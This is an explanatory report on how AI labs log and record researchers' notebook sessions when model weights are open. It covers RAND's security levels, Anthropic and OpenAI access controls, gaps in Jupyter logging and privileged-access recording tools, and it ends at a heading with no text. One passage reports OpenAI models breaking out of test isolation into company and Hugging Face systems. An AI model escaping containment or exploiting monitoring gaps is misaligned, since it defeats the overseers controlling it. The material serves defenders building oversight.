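# Session Recording and Audit Logging of Researchers' Notebook Access to Protected AI Models

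## Why researchers open checkpoints live, and why labs want a record

Session recording and audit logging are two ways for an organisation to keep track of what people do on its computers. An audit log lists events, such as a login or the opening of a file, each with a time and an identity. A session recording captures a whole working session as text, keystrokes or video, so that someone can replay it later. Banks and government agencies have long used both. AI companies have a newer reason to want them, because their researchers often need to open a valuable model and inspect its internals directly, and anyone who can do that can usually also steal the model.

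### What a checkpoint holds

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program for combining them. When a user types a question, the program turns the text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights in layer after layer, and turns the result back into text. Training starts the weights at random values and repeatedly adjusts them so that the model's predictions get slightly better each time. The trained weights determine how the model behaves, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model.

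A big training run can take weeks or months on thousands of chips, and some of those chips will fail along the way. So the training software regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. If the run crashes, engineers restart it from the latest checkpoint. Researchers like to keep the old ones as a history of how the model developed, so a lab may hold dozens of nearly finished models.

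Checkpoints are valuable to thieves, who get a trained model without paying to train it. The most detailed public proposal for protecting them is still *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by RAND, a US non-profit research organisation. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would pay only to run the model, which cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens by the estimate RAND used (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also escapes the developer's supervision, because a company can refuse or monitor dangerous requests only on a copy it runs itself.

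### Two jobs that need the weights open

Much of this research happens in notebooks, which are browser documents made of cells of code. The researcher runs one cell, looks at the result below it, and decides what to put in the next. A program called the notebook server passes the code to the notebook kernel, the process that runs it and holds its data in memory. A large part of the appeal is that the kernel keeps a big model, which is slow to load, in memory while the researcher tries one idea after another.

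During training, engineers expect the loss, a measure of how bad the model's predictions are, to drift downwards. If it shoots up and stays there, a researcher might load the last checkpoint from before the jump and the first one from after it, then compare them layer by layer. They would look for weights that have grown enormous or turned into "not a number", the marker that a computer stores when a calculation has no valid result. If one layer stands out, they might run the batch of training text from just before the jump through both copies to see where the results start to differ. The cause could be corrupted data, a badly chosen setting or a single faulty chip. It would be very hard to write this investigation out in advance, because the researcher chooses each step based on what the last one showed.

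The other common job is looking at activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes an input. Unlike the weights, they change with each input. They are the main data for interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside models. A researcher attaches a small function to a chosen layer, runs text through the model and records that layer's activations. For example, the researcher can run a few hundred true sentences and a few hundred false ones, then look for a pattern in the activations that distinguishes the two groups. To test whether the model uses the pattern, the researcher overwrites it partway through a run and checks whether the answer changes. Some studies then examine the weights to trace which later parts of the network respond to the pattern.

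Both jobs are routine, and both usually put the whole model into the memory of a process that does whatever the researcher types.

### Why reading is so close to copying

A company can encrypt its weights in storage and guard the keys, but ordinary computation needs the weights unencrypted, so this protection ends when work starts. Inside the notebook kernel, the model is a variable like any other. Direct read access, as RAND puts it, "enables trivial copying". Code that averages a layer's weights has to read all of them, and nothing in the machine stops code with that access from also writing them somewhere else.

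Limiting researchers to a narrower set of commands protects the weights less than one might expect. RAND points out that a user can retrieve every weight by repeatedly calling a function that returns one at a time. It also warns that an engineer could easily extract the weights even through a function that runs the model and scores it by a formula the user chooses.

Frontier models, meaning the most capable of their time, take up terabytes. Their size helps the defender, because moving terabytes out of a building or a network takes time and tends to be noticeable.

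The concern here is insiders, meaning people with legitimate access who misuse it or whose accounts someone else is misusing. The two cases can look much the same on the lab's systems, because both involve permitted actions from a valid account.

### RAND's five security levels

For its report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff members of frontier AI companies but only two specialists in insider threats. It used the interviews to define five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each based on the attackers a lab should be able to withstand. Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it. RAND offers the levels as a yardstick for security teams and states that they are not a compliance standard. All five include some recording of access to weights.

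| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it adds on watching access |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | A log of which account accessed the weights, and when |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or opportunistic effort | A record of all sensitive interactions, in storage that accepts new entries but no edits |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Manual monitoring of a sample, plus automated anomaly detection |
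| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware protection for the monitoring logs, and alerts that run over them |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone who physically enters |

The SL2 row already covers a researcher working in a notebook. RAND treats any direct access to the weights, and any code that can reach them, as sensitive, and calls for the lab to record all such interactions for review. It doesn't specify how much a record should contain, so either one line per session or a full replay might satisfy the wording.

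SL2 also allows researchers to copy the weights to a separate server to work with them, provided that each copy has the same protections. RAND leaves insiders out of the SL2 threat model, even though it calls them one of the biggest risks that a lab at this level faces. Its scale therefore introduces logging at SL2 but serious measures to stop insiders only at SL3, where it uses other methods.

### SL3 and its three permitted interfaces

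At SL3, the lab removes direct read access to the weights, even for authorised staff. Those who need to work with the weights use an interface that makes copying hard. RAND describes three designs that would qualify and lets a lab's security team reject or add to them.

One option is a set of certified functions, each approved by the security team only if it would be difficult to abuse for extracting the full weights. Ordinary use fits this easily, because text goes in and the model's words, or its scores for possible next words, come out. For further training, RAND suggests two functions for trusted researchers. The first accepts numerical inputs and returns the final layer's results. The second takes corrections to that layer and works them backwards to the inputs. These would support a good deal of training research, but the activation study above needs the layers in between, so somebody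 would have to write and certify more functions for it. Debugging fits worse, because the person looking for a fault does not yet know which function to ask for.

Another design lets researchers run any code they like, with full read access, in an environment that caps how much data can leave. RAND gives the example of capping total output across all users at less than 1 percent of the size of the weights per year. It recommends this design for flexible or spontaneous work, but acknowledges that tools may need improvement so that people don't use up their allowance by accident.

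Another option is an isolated network, where engineers work freely with the weights and take as much output as they want, on machines with no network connection and with USB, Bluetooth and other links disabled. Security staff make sure that no electronic device enters or leaves the room, so people can take out only what they remember or write on paper, which is very little compared with a terabyte. RAND finds this promising for the most demanding work but says it costs more and is difficult to scale.

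The number of people with access matters as much as the design. RAND would allow 100 people to run arbitrary code with capped output, 50 to use the isolated network, and 20 to make copies of the weights. Everyone would have to renew their access periodically. Security staff would review sensitive actions beforehand, which RAND concedes may cause significant delay. Copying the full weights, for example to set up a new data centre, would require approval from several people each time, including a senior executive.

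The experts disagreed about these numbers. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the count falls drastically, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. They also disagreed strongly about output caps. Some thought caps were extremely useful and nearly painless, while others said they don't work and would seriously hinder legitimate research. The SL3 limits are therefore an informed compromise, and RAND presents no experiment that tests them.

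People also monitor use of the model by inspecting the inputs and outputs of a sample of interactions, chosen at random or deliberately. Software looks for anomalies, such as a jump in data volume, unusually long connections, or more model output than a human could read. It also combines each user's behaviour across many sessions, so that a slow leak in small portions might still be noticed. RAND also wants staff to know about the monitoring, which it hopes will deter some of them.

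### The gap that recording fills

RAND also notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research, satisfy none of the three designs because they give the user full access to the weights. It names no programs, but its description applies to notebooks used for the two jobs above, where researchers load the checkpoint, keep it in memory and probe it.

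The problem is the usual notebook setup, in which the same session has the whole model in memory and an ordinary way to send data out. In principle, a lab could keep the notebook but run its kernel inside the capped environment, which allows arbitrary code, and let out only charts and summaries. It could also put the notebook in the isolated room.

Rebuilding that arrangement takes engineering work and slows people down. A lab might want recording instead because it seems to avoid both problems. The researchers keep their tools, the security team gets an account of what they did, and nobody has to certify a function or guard a room. In RAND's scheme, though, a record never replaces a restricted interface. A lab at SL3 has both, and the interface is what limits how much can leave.

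### Where the labs stand in 2026

Anthropic has published the most concrete account of how its own staff access model weights. In May 2025 it described the measures behind its ASL-3 Security Standard, the company's own benchmark for models that could seriously help someone build chemical or biological weapons. An employee who needs access to weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. The company also limits how fast data can leave the environments that hold weights, a control it called preliminary, and collects security events in a central log for automated analysis.

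A process like that should leave a good audit trail of who asked, why, when and with whose consent. Anthropic also lists monitoring of access to weights among its tasks, but it does not describe any record of what people do once a session opens. Under ASL-3, it promises robust controls against "basic" insiders, whom it defines as people *without* access to systems that process weights. Anyone who has such access, or can request it for a limited time, falls under "sophisticated" insider risk, which ASL-3 leaves out. Anthropic therefore does not claim that the standard would stop a researcher who has a checkpoint open in a notebook. It did commit to strengthening these protections as it prepares for higher levels.

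Anthropic has since considered options close to RAND's. Its *Previous goals* (2026) records that in February 2026 it listed candidates for ambitious security projects, including a pilot in which all interaction with its models, including internal research and training, would go through programming interfaces instead of raw weights. This would be nearly the same as applying RAND's certified functions to everyone. By April Anthropic had chosen two projects. It left out the pilot but included a small mock-up of a research environment under extreme security, including isolated networks. In May it reported being sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes, mostly to find out how much they would reduce productivity, and planned to move some systems that run models, though not its research as a whole, into isolated environments. It has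 not published a figure for that reduction.

Anthropic is moving towards more recording. In its current Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to reach an "eyes on everything" state by 1 January 2027. It wants comprehensive, central records of all its critical AI development activities, and it wants AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, which include its own AI systems as well as its staff. If the company means this literally, the records should cover notebook sessions in which researchers open model weights. The public roadmap does not mention these sessions, but Anthropic redacts it partly to avoid telling attackers about its current protections.

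OpenAI made its recent changes in response to an accident with its models. In July 2026, during tests of hacking ability, several OpenAI models broke out of their isolation and into parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets online. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing or securing them, and the executives ignored them. The emails concerned what the models might do, rather than what a colleague might do with a checkpoint.

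The response still affected researchers. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved and restricted research access to it. In August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported cutting back standing privileges, which are permissions that stay on even when nobody needs them, and improving how it collects and monitors security logs. It acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the wider effort to secure its research environments. A week later, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it added, without elaborating, that it was "further controlling access to model weights".

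The action plan in OpenAI's technical report on the incident is more specific and mostly concerns networks. The company is narrowing outbound connections from its research clusters and adding detectors for exfiltration and unusual data volumes. It is also setting a common monitoring baseline that covers identity and access management, and installing more sensors on individual machines. Some of these measures would presumably catch a person moving a checkpoint as well as a model doing so. But OpenAI wrote the plan with runaway software in mind, and it contains no commitment to record what researchers do while they have weights open in a session.

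A broader complaint about OpenAI's security surfaced in November, shortly after federal agents charged one of its engineers with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Reuters spoke to five people familiar with the matter for a story that AsiaOne published as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). They said staff had raised concerns with leaders and the board since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and that some had concluded management cared more about keeping pace with rivals. Their main example was a single shared repository that held most of the company's code, where anyone with access could read the details of projects unrelated to their own work.

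OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and nation-states, and that its recent actions show the security programme is working. It also said that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories under strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain model weights. Given that last point, the story is not evidence that too many people could open checkpoints, though it is decent evidence of a culture in which speed often took priority over security. One of the sources agreed with OpenAI that the company has since restricted access to sensitive work.

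Anthropic has publicly described how its staff get access to weights, who approves it and that it is time-limited, while OpenAI has said only that it is tightening access and cutting back standing privileges. In these documents, neither company says whether it records its researchers' notebook sessions, how much a recording would capture, who would review it or how long the company would keep it.

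## What Jupyter and JupyterHub record, and what they miss

A lab that wants to record notebook sessions has to decide where in the software to put the recorder. It will already have some records, because notebook software writes logs for its own purposes. Jupyter is the most widely used open-source notebook system. *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* (Cao, 2024) cites an estimate of 11 million public Jupyter notebooks on GitHub and calls Jupyter the main way AI researchers reach academic supercomputers.

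### One cell and the programs that handle it

Suppose a researcher, Alice, is trying to find out why the loss jumped during a training run. She wants to know whether one layer of a checkpoint contains unusually large weights, so she types three lines into a notebook cell:

```
weights = torch.load("/models/run7/step90000.pt")
layer = weights["layers.12.weight"]
print(layer.mean(), layer.abs().max())
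```

The first line reads the checkpoint from storage into memory. The second selects one layer, and the third prints the average of its weights and the size of the largest one. A frontier model would fill many files, but the code would pass through Jupyter the same way.

*Characterising Bugs in Jupyter Platform* (2025) counts the notebook document as a fourth part of Jupyter, alongside the browser, the notebook server and the notebook kernel. The notebook document is a text file in JSON format that holds Alice's code and notes. For Python, the notebook kernel is normally a program called IPython.

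Organisations with many users often run Jupyter behind JupyterHub. *Jupyter as Common Technology Platform for Interactive HPC Services* (Milligan, 2018) describes how this works at the University of Minnesota's supercomputing institute. Users connect to a proxy, which sends new arrivals to the hub. The hub checks who they are and starts a notebook server for each of them. The proxy then forwards each user's traffic to their own server. That server normally runs with the user's permissions, so it can open whatever the user can.

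### Logging in

The first record of Alice's day is her login. The hub's log contains logins and the start and stop of each user's notebook server, according to a reply in the forum thread *How to collect a user login history log*. The reply added that an administrator could extract the relevant lines with log-management software, or add code to the login and server-start steps that immediately alerts a remote auditing system.

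JupyterHub can also write structured events, entries with fixed fields that other software can read reliably. JupyterHub's *Event logging and telemetry* lists only one type of event, for actions on users' servers. The hub records no events until an administrator chooses a destination for them. Each event contains the action (start or stop), the user's name and the server's name. According to JupyterHub's documentation, the username in an event may differ from the one in the organisation's login system, so an investigator may have to match the two.

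A security team could use these logs to establish that Alice had a notebook server running from 10:00 a.m. to 4:30 p.m., but the logs would contain nothing about checkpoints.

### From the browser to the notebook server

When Alice opens her notebook, the browser sends the notebook server an ordinary web request for the file. The server's standard one-line log format, defined in the source code of Jupyter's *Log utilities*, includes the status code, the type of request, the web address, the username, the sender's network address and the number of milliseconds the request took. The server logs a little more detail for failed requests. It treats successful requests as debugging messages, which it leaves out by default. Servers started by JupyterHub log more messages, including successful requests.

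The username on that line is fairly good evidence under JupyterHub because it traces back to an actual login. According to JupyterHub's documentation, each user's server checks the visitor's credentials with the hub before letting a request through.

To run code, the browser opens a WebSocket, a connection that stays open and lets both sides send messages at any time. This produces a log line along these lines (the details are invented):

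```
101 GET /user/alice/api/kernels/81da/channels (alice@10.0.0.5) 3.00ms
```

HTTP status code 101 means the connection is switching to a different protocol. After the switch, the code Alice runs travels inside the open connection and adds no new lines to the request log, so the log doesn't show how many cells she ran.

Alice now runs her cell, and the browser sends an `execute_request` message. Jupyter's messaging documentation, currently at version 5.5, specifies its contents. The most important field, `code`, holds her three lines word for word. Other fields control whether the code goes into the history, whether it may ask her for typed input, and whether an error cancels the cells waiting behind it. A header adds a unique message ID, a session ID, a username and the time.

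This message would make an excellent audit entry. The notebook server has the whole of it in hand and simply doesn't log it.

The username in the header is weak evidence of who sent a message, because the sending program fills it in. The field exists so that people who share a notebook kernel can see whose message is whose. Every message normally has a cryptographic signature, but it proves only that the sender had the key for that kernel. It would be safer for a recorder to take Alice's identity from the hub login instead.

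### Into the notebook kernel and back

The notebook server passes the request to the notebook kernel through a messaging library called ZeroMQ. Requests and replies use one channel, which Jupyter calls the shell. On another, called IOPub, the notebook kernel broadcasts what it is doing to every program that has connected to it. (There are three more, for typed input, for control commands such as shutdown, and for checking that the connection is alive.) Alice's cell then sets off this sequence:

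1. The notebook kernel broadcasts that it is busy.
2. It broadcasts an `execute_input` message, which repeats her code and adds the cell's running number.
3. It runs the code. The operating system reads the checkpoint from storage, and Python calculates the two figures.
4. It broadcasts a `stream` message with the text that the cell printed. Charts and error reports have message types of their own.
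5. It sends an `execute_reply`, which reports whether the code ran successfully.
6. It broadcasts that it is idle.

Each of these messages includes a copy of the header from Alice's request, so a recorder can match each output to its cell. The notebook server then sends the messages back through the WebSocket, and the two figures appear below her code.

The third step is the important one for security, but Jupyter sends no message about it. The messages include the checkpoint's path only because Alice typed it, and the figures only because she printed them. Someone with a copy of every message could also guess from the long gap between "busy" and "idle" that the cell had loaded something big, but they would need a log from the operating system or the storage system to confirm that the file was opened.

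The session IDs also help show how long the model stayed in memory. A notebook kernel gets a new ID whenever it restarts, and restarting clears its memory. With all the messages, an investigator could work out roughly when Alice's copy of the weights entered and left that process's memory.

### What is left afterwards

Jupyter leaves two records of Alice's code, and both exist for her convenience.

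IPython's input history lists the code that the notebook kernel has run. It numbers each session and each input, and a program can request a range of entries, the most recent ones, or those that match a pattern. These requests mainly serve text consoles, and the notebook interface never uses them. The history is better evidence than the notebook document because it records what ran and in what order. It isn't complete, though, because the protocol lets some code run without being recorded, such as the housekeeping queries that interfaces send. Many notebook kernels for other languages don't support history requests. IPython keeps the history in a database file in the user's folder, where the user can change it.

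The other record is the saved notebook, which may not match what the researcher ran. Suppose Alice runs her cell for layer 12, changes the 12 to a 13, and saves without running it again. The file now pairs the code for layer 13 with the results for layer 12. If she deletes the cell, both disappear from the file. A jump in the cells' execution numbers, such as from 4 to 9, probably means something is missing. But researchers routinely rerun and delete cells, so such gaps are normal.

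An administrator can add to these records with Jupyter's general event system, which JupyterHub's server events also use. Jupyter's *Configure applications to emit events* explains that an application starts recording when someone registers a handler, a small piece of code that sends events to a file or elsewhere. Debian's copy of the notebook server's source code lists three families of events, which cover files, notebook kernels, and the gateway client that reaches kernels on other machines, but not the code in a cell. The file events concern files that people handle through Jupyter's interface, so they would not include a checkpoint that Alice's code opened directly.

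### What administrators found when they looked

Administrators have complained for years that Jupyter's logs don't record users' code. In the forum thread *Audit user activity* (2023), an administrator whose security team wanted to see which commands users ran posted the system's log lines. They contain usernames, network addresses, times and web addresses, but no code. Several don't reflect anything the user did, so the number of log lines isn't a reliable measure of a researcher's activity. For example, two requests for resource statistics arrive exactly five seconds apart, which looks like a web page refreshing itself.

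The first suggestion in the thread was to check the user's own server log instead of the hub's, but the administrator replied that the lines came from the user's server. The next suggestion was to turn on debug logging, with the caveat that it probably would not show the commands either.

An administrator in another thread, *Auditing in jupyterhub*, had already tried Jupyter's event system, then called telemetry, and found it too high-level to audit Python or terminal commands. The replies recommended custom logging in general terms. When the administrator asked for documentation, another user linked to unrelated instructions for analysing drone flight logs.

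Cao, who works at a US supercomputing centre, writes that Jupyter's logs mostly help developers track usability and performance, and knew of no security monitoring system built for Jupyter. In February 2024, a member of the project's security group proposed drafting a guide for IT departments on which records to preserve after a suspected break-in, according to the group's meeting notes (Jupyter, 2024).

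A default JupyterHub installation would not meet even the logging requirement of SL1, the lowest of RAND's security levels, because none of its logs record when someone opens a checkpoint. The storage system would have to log that. A lab that interprets SL2 as also requiring a record of the code researchers run would have to add a way to capture it.

### Four places to capture more

**Inside the notebook kernel.** Cao wants Jupyter to ship with a tracing tool in the notebook kernel that logs users' commands, starting with Python. A tool there receives code from any interface. It could in principle also record some of what Python does when it runs the code, such as opening files. But it would run in the same process as Alice's code and with the same permissions, so she could interfere with it.

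There is also more than one notebook kernel to modify. Milligan counted 104 in 2018, for around 60 programming languages, and the Minnesota institute lets users build their own. A lab that chose this method would have to control which kernels its researchers can start.

In *Logging all notebook activity sent to the kernel*, Elgridly (2017) described setting up Jupyter for people who worked with federal data, and said the auditors were getting nervous. Thomas Kluyver, a Jupyter developer, replied that Jupyter had no setting to log the code sent from the browser to the kernel, but that there were two ways to build one.

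The simpler option was to connect a second program to the notebook kernel and save the `execute_input` messages it broadcasts. This requires every kernel to broadcast those messages properly and the listener to detect each new kernel. Kluyver thought it might be more robust to add a few lines to the notebook server where it receives and repackages each `execute_request`. This approach would miss anyone who reached the kernel through another interface.

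The notebook server usually runs under the user's own account, so a lab worried about insiders would do better to record sessions in a separate proxy. In the thread *Implementing Audit Logging?*, an administrator who wanted to log Python commands came to the same idea, but nobody there knew of a finished product. JupyterHub's own proxy would be a natural place for the recorder, because it already forwards all traffic between browsers and notebook servers and runs on a machine that the administrators control. A recorder there could save the code and output where the researcher couldn't access them.

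Newer versions of Jupyter can encrypt messages between the notebook server and the notebook kernel, which affects the listening method. Encryption is off by default, and Jupyter's *Transport security for kernels* warns that without it, any process on the same machine that can reach the right ports can read the messages. This makes recording easy, but it also lets a colleague on a shared machine snoop. Jupyter's *Changelog* shows that a June 2026 release of the notebook server added a single switch to turn on encryption for every notebook kernel that supports it. Labs should probably use it, but a listener then needs the right key to connect.

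A network monitor watches traffic from outside, so users can't easily tamper with it, but it can't read much of that traffic. Cao reports that Jupyter's encrypted WebSocket traffic is a challenge even for Zeek, a leading open-source monitoring tool, and that checking ever more traffic could slow scientific computing unacceptably. Zeek's developers had begun work on reading WebSockets, but a joint project between Jupyter and Zeek had stalled by January 2024 because nobody had time for it. When the notebook server and kernel share a machine, as they often do, the messages between them never cross the network.

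A monitor can measure where data goes and how much of it. This was enough for Elgridly's auditors, although the project had set out to record what people typed. When someone asked in 2020 how the project had turned out, Elgridly replied that the team had satisfied the auditors by monitoring network use and raising an alert when a significant amount of data left. In some cases, the team also confined transfers to a private network.

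Logging in the operating system catches activity that Jupyter never handles, because every program has to go through the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. One respondent in *Audit user activity* argued that this is the only way to get records good enough for an audit, provided that users can't gain administrator rights. The respondent recommended Falco, a tool that monitors containers (the isolated environments in which many organisations run each user's server) and sends its events to a separate, secure place.

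People in the thread had trouble setting this up. One of them tried auditd, the standard Linux audit program. It worked on the host machine, but its entries didn't show which container, and therefore which user, a command came from. Another tool, Sysdig, gave container names and recorded terminal commands, but it missed some commands that users started from notebook cells, and nobody in the thread worked out why.

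Operating-system logs also miss computations on a checkpoint once it is in memory. They would show that Alice's process opened the file, but not what she wanted to know about layer 12, because averaging a layer is plain arithmetic, which the operating system doesn't log.

### Products that log every cell

Some commercial notebooks can capture code without any of this work. Datalore, a notebook product from the software company JetBrains, has an event called `run_cell`. The sample in JetBrains' *Enable user activity logging* (2024) contains the time, a user ID, a file ID and the full text of the cell, `print(123)`, but has no field for the output. The user ID is a string of random-looking characters, so a reviewer has to look up whose it is.

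The data platform Databricks has a similar event, `runCommand`. According to Databricks' *Enable verbose audit logs*, the event records the cell's text, running time and status, along with IDs for the notebook and the command. A separate version covers notebooks that run as scheduled jobs. For Databricks on Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft's *Audit log system table reference* includes a query that lists the latest 100 notebook commands with the time and the user's email address.

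Databricks and JetBrains both leave the feature off until an administrator enables it. Databricks logs when somebody turns it on or off, which helps explain gaps in the record. JetBrains' sample configuration keeps logs for 30 days, up to 30 gigabytes. A lab that used this configuration without sending the logs elsewhere would no longer have the relevant logs if it discovered a theft two months later.

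For Alice's cell, the Databricks log would contain her three lines and whether they worked, but not the two figures, because the result field is always empty. Omitting results keeps the log small and keeps much sensitive output out of it. But an investigator who wants to know what Alice saw would have to rerun the code on the same checkpoint with the same variables in memory.

### Why code alone is not enough

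Cells depend on each other, so a log of single cells can be hard to interpret. Alice might load the checkpoint in one cell and use it in fifty later cells, none of which would contain the file's name. Fiorito's *Monitoring Notebook Command Logs With Static Analysis Tools* describes the same problem with passwords at Databricks. If a user puts a password into a variable in one cell and prints the variable in another, a keyword search of each cell will not connect the two cells.

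Fiorito's solution is to sort the commands by time, group them into sessions, and run each session through a program that analyses code without executing it. The reviewer specifies which functions supply sensitive data and which functions shouldn't receive it, and the program looks for a route from the first group to the second. A lab could presumably treat the function that loads a checkpoint as a source. Fiorito says this doesn't replace access controls or tools that stop data from leaving.

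Such analysis is also limited to the code in the log. If a cell calls a function from another file, the log will contain the function's name but not its code. Researchers routinely write cells this way because it is good practice to keep long code out of notebooks. An investigator who finds the file may still read the wrong version if it has changed since the cell ran, so the lab would need to keep the history of its code alongside the cell log.

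Other activity doesn't involve running a cell. Jupyter's web interface includes a terminal, where people type commands directly to the operating system. Microsoft's *Diagnostic log reference* for Databricks lists notebook events, the web terminal and remote logins as separate categories. A cell can also start a second program, called a child process, whose later actions don't pass through the kernel's messages. Even within the notebook, code can run when someone moves a slider in an interactive chart, and background work can continue after the kernel has reported that it is idle. These are all normal features that researchers use, and a lab needs other recorders to cover them, such as the terminal and system-call recorders in the next section.

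Alice can alter IPython's history, the saved notebook and any logging code inside her server from her own account. The reply in *Audit user activity* noted that even if the notebook server logged commands, the user could alter its code to "emit false info or redact info". Such records are still useful for reconstructing an honest mistake, or the work of a colleague who had no reason to hide anything, but they are weak evidence for or against a suspect. A copy that a proxy or the operating system sends straight to another machine is much stronger evidence, and comparing it with the user's own history might reveal that someone has changed one of them.

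The table sets out what each recording point can contribute.

| Recording point | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| JupyterHub log | Logins, and the start and stop of each user's server | Everything the user does on the server |
| Notebook server's request log | User, network address, time and web address | Code and output, which travel inside the WebSocket |
| Jupyter's structured events, once enabled | Actions on notebook kernels, and on files through Jupyter's interface | Cell code, and files that the code opens itself |
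| IPython's input history | Code in the order it ran | Usually the output; the user can edit it |
| Saved notebook | Code, notes and results at the last save | Deleted cells, earlier versions and the true order |
| Modified notebook kernel | Code from any interface, and possibly some of its effects | Terminals and unmodified notebook kernels; the user may be able to interfere |
| Proxy that reads messages | Code and output, outside the user's control | Effects that produce no message, and anything that takes another route |
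| Network monitoring | Destination, time and volume of traffic | Encrypted contents, and activity within one machine |
| Operating-system logging | Files opened, programs started and connections made | Calculations in memory, and the Python code behind an action |
| Datalore and Databricks cell logs | Cell text, user and time | Output, code in other files, and work in terminals |

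## How privileged access tools record a session

A lab can also record its researchers from outside Jupyter, using privileged access management (PAM). PAM tools control access to an organisation's most sensitive machines, granting it for a limited time and recording what users do. Vendors designed them mainly for system administrators, who can often read or delete anything on the machines they run. A researcher with a checkpoint open has similar power over one very valuable set of files.

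### From request to expiry

Suppose Alice's lab keeps its checkpoints on machines that nobody can reach directly. She opens the PAM tool, picks the machine she needs, and states her reason and how long she expects to take. A rule might approve a routine request automatically, if she belongs to the right team, for example, and send a more sensitive one to a colleague for approval. Anthropic's process for access to weights follows this pattern, with a justification and a second approver.

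The tool then issues a credential, such as a digital certificate, that works only on that machine and expires after a few hours. Alice never holds a permanent password to the machine, so nobody can steal one from her.

The researcher's connection goes through a gateway. SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to a remote machine, encrypts traffic from end to end, so a gateway that only forwards the traffic can't record its contents. Teleport, a commercial access tool, has a mode in which the gateway acts as the destination. It decrypts the researcher's traffic, opens its own connection to the real machine, and copies what passes between the researcher and the machine. By default, Teleport records on the destination machine instead, where the traffic is already readable.

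The lab has to decide what should happen if the recorder fails. In Teleport's synchronous mode, the recorder sends each event to a central service as it happens, and Teleport ends the session if an event can't be recorded. In asynchronous mode, the recorder writes to a local disk and uploads the recording afterwards. A network fault then doesn't interrupt the session, but the delay leaves more opportunity to alter or delete the file before the upload. The disk can also fill up, and HashiCorp's *Session recording* warns that its access tool, Boundary, may be unable to record if a gateway runs out of space. For model weights, synchronous mode makes more sense, even though it will sometimes cut off a researcher who has done nothing wrong.

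In PrivX, another access tool, a session and its recording end when the user's access token expires, according to the manual *Session Recording and Playback*.

### Terminal text

A terminal session is a stream of characters, so the simplest recorder saves a copy of those characters. *Configuring session recording by using the CLI* describes how tlog, the session recorder in Red Hat's version of Linux, does this. When a user logs in, tlog starts in place of the shell, the program that accepts typed commands. It then starts the real shell and copies everything that passes between the shell and the terminal.

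ManKier's *tlog-rec-session.conf* lists the default settings. The program first prints "ATTENTION! Your session is being recorded!" and then records what the terminal displays, but not what the user types. The recording usually still includes the user's commands, because terminals normally display them as they are typed.

Text is easy to search. According to Scribery's guide, *Tlog*, the tlog program saves sessions in JSON so that they can be loaded into a search engine such as Elasticsearch. An investigator could then find a session from a particular machine in the past week and replay it at double speed. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a comparable tool, Session Manager, which can log commands and their output and trigger an automatic response to something a user does, according to AWS's *Enabling and disabling session logging*.

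Administrators can also record single commands. The program sudo lets permitted users run commands with another account's rights, usually the administrator's. Arch Linux's copy of the sudo manual lists separate switches for logging each command's input and output. Sudo can also send the terminal's input and output and the program's own data streams to a central log server as separate messages, according to *sudo_logsrv.proto(5)*. A lab could use this to record only the program that opens checkpoints, provided that everyone had to run that program through sudo.

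A terminal recording shows only what appeared on the screen. If Alice runs a script, Teleport keeps the script's output but not the commands inside it. An option in sudo helps by logging every program that a command starts, but it can slow down scripts that start many programs. tlog can't tell apart terminals inside a graphical desktop and doesn't record them. Red Hat warns that recordings of the root user, who has full control of the machine, are unreliable for auditing because root can turn the recorder off.

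### Keystrokes

Keystroke recorders keep what the user typed, including mistakes. If someone types "lz", deletes the "z" and types "s", the record contains all four key presses. This makes raw keystrokes awkward to search, because a corrected command may not appear as continuous text.

The bigger drawback of recording keystrokes is that it can capture passwords. Recording of typed input is off by default in tlog for security reasons, and Teleport doesn't capture keystrokes in terminals or remote desktops.

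When Alice works in a notebook, she types in the browser on her laptop, and the browser sends the whole cell to the server when she runs it, so a recorder on the server never receives her individual keystrokes. An investigator would lose little, because the code that ran is more useful than the typing that led up to it.

### Screen recordings

During a remote desktop session, Teleport records the screen and mouse movements. PrivX saves the remote-desktop protocol's data stream, and its player turns the stream back into pictures.

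This recording would show more of a notebook session than the other usual PAM recordings. It would capture Alice's code, the two numbers her cell printed, any charts she drew, and even her moving a slider in an interactive chart. The Databricks cell log has none of these results.

Screen recordings can't be searched as text. An investigator can look up a recording by user and time, but then has to watch it or run text-recognition software on it. The recording also omits anything that never appears on the screen, such as a background process or the code inside a function from another file. If a researcher scrolls quickly past a long output, the recording may show it only as a blur.

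### Web requests

PAM tools can also proxy web applications. When Teleport does this, it logs an event for each request and groups the events into five-minute chunks. These entries are easy to search, but they don't include a picture of the page.

For a notebook, such a log would probably contain little more than Jupyter's own request log, which leaves out the code.

Teleport records database sessions much better, because it decodes their protocols and captures each query a user sends. A lab would want each notebook cell captured the same way. This should be feasible, since Jupyter publishes its message format and the code is in a labelled field. But Teleport's manual lists SSH, Kubernetes (a system for managing containers), desktop, web application and database sessions, with no separate type for notebooks.

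### System calls

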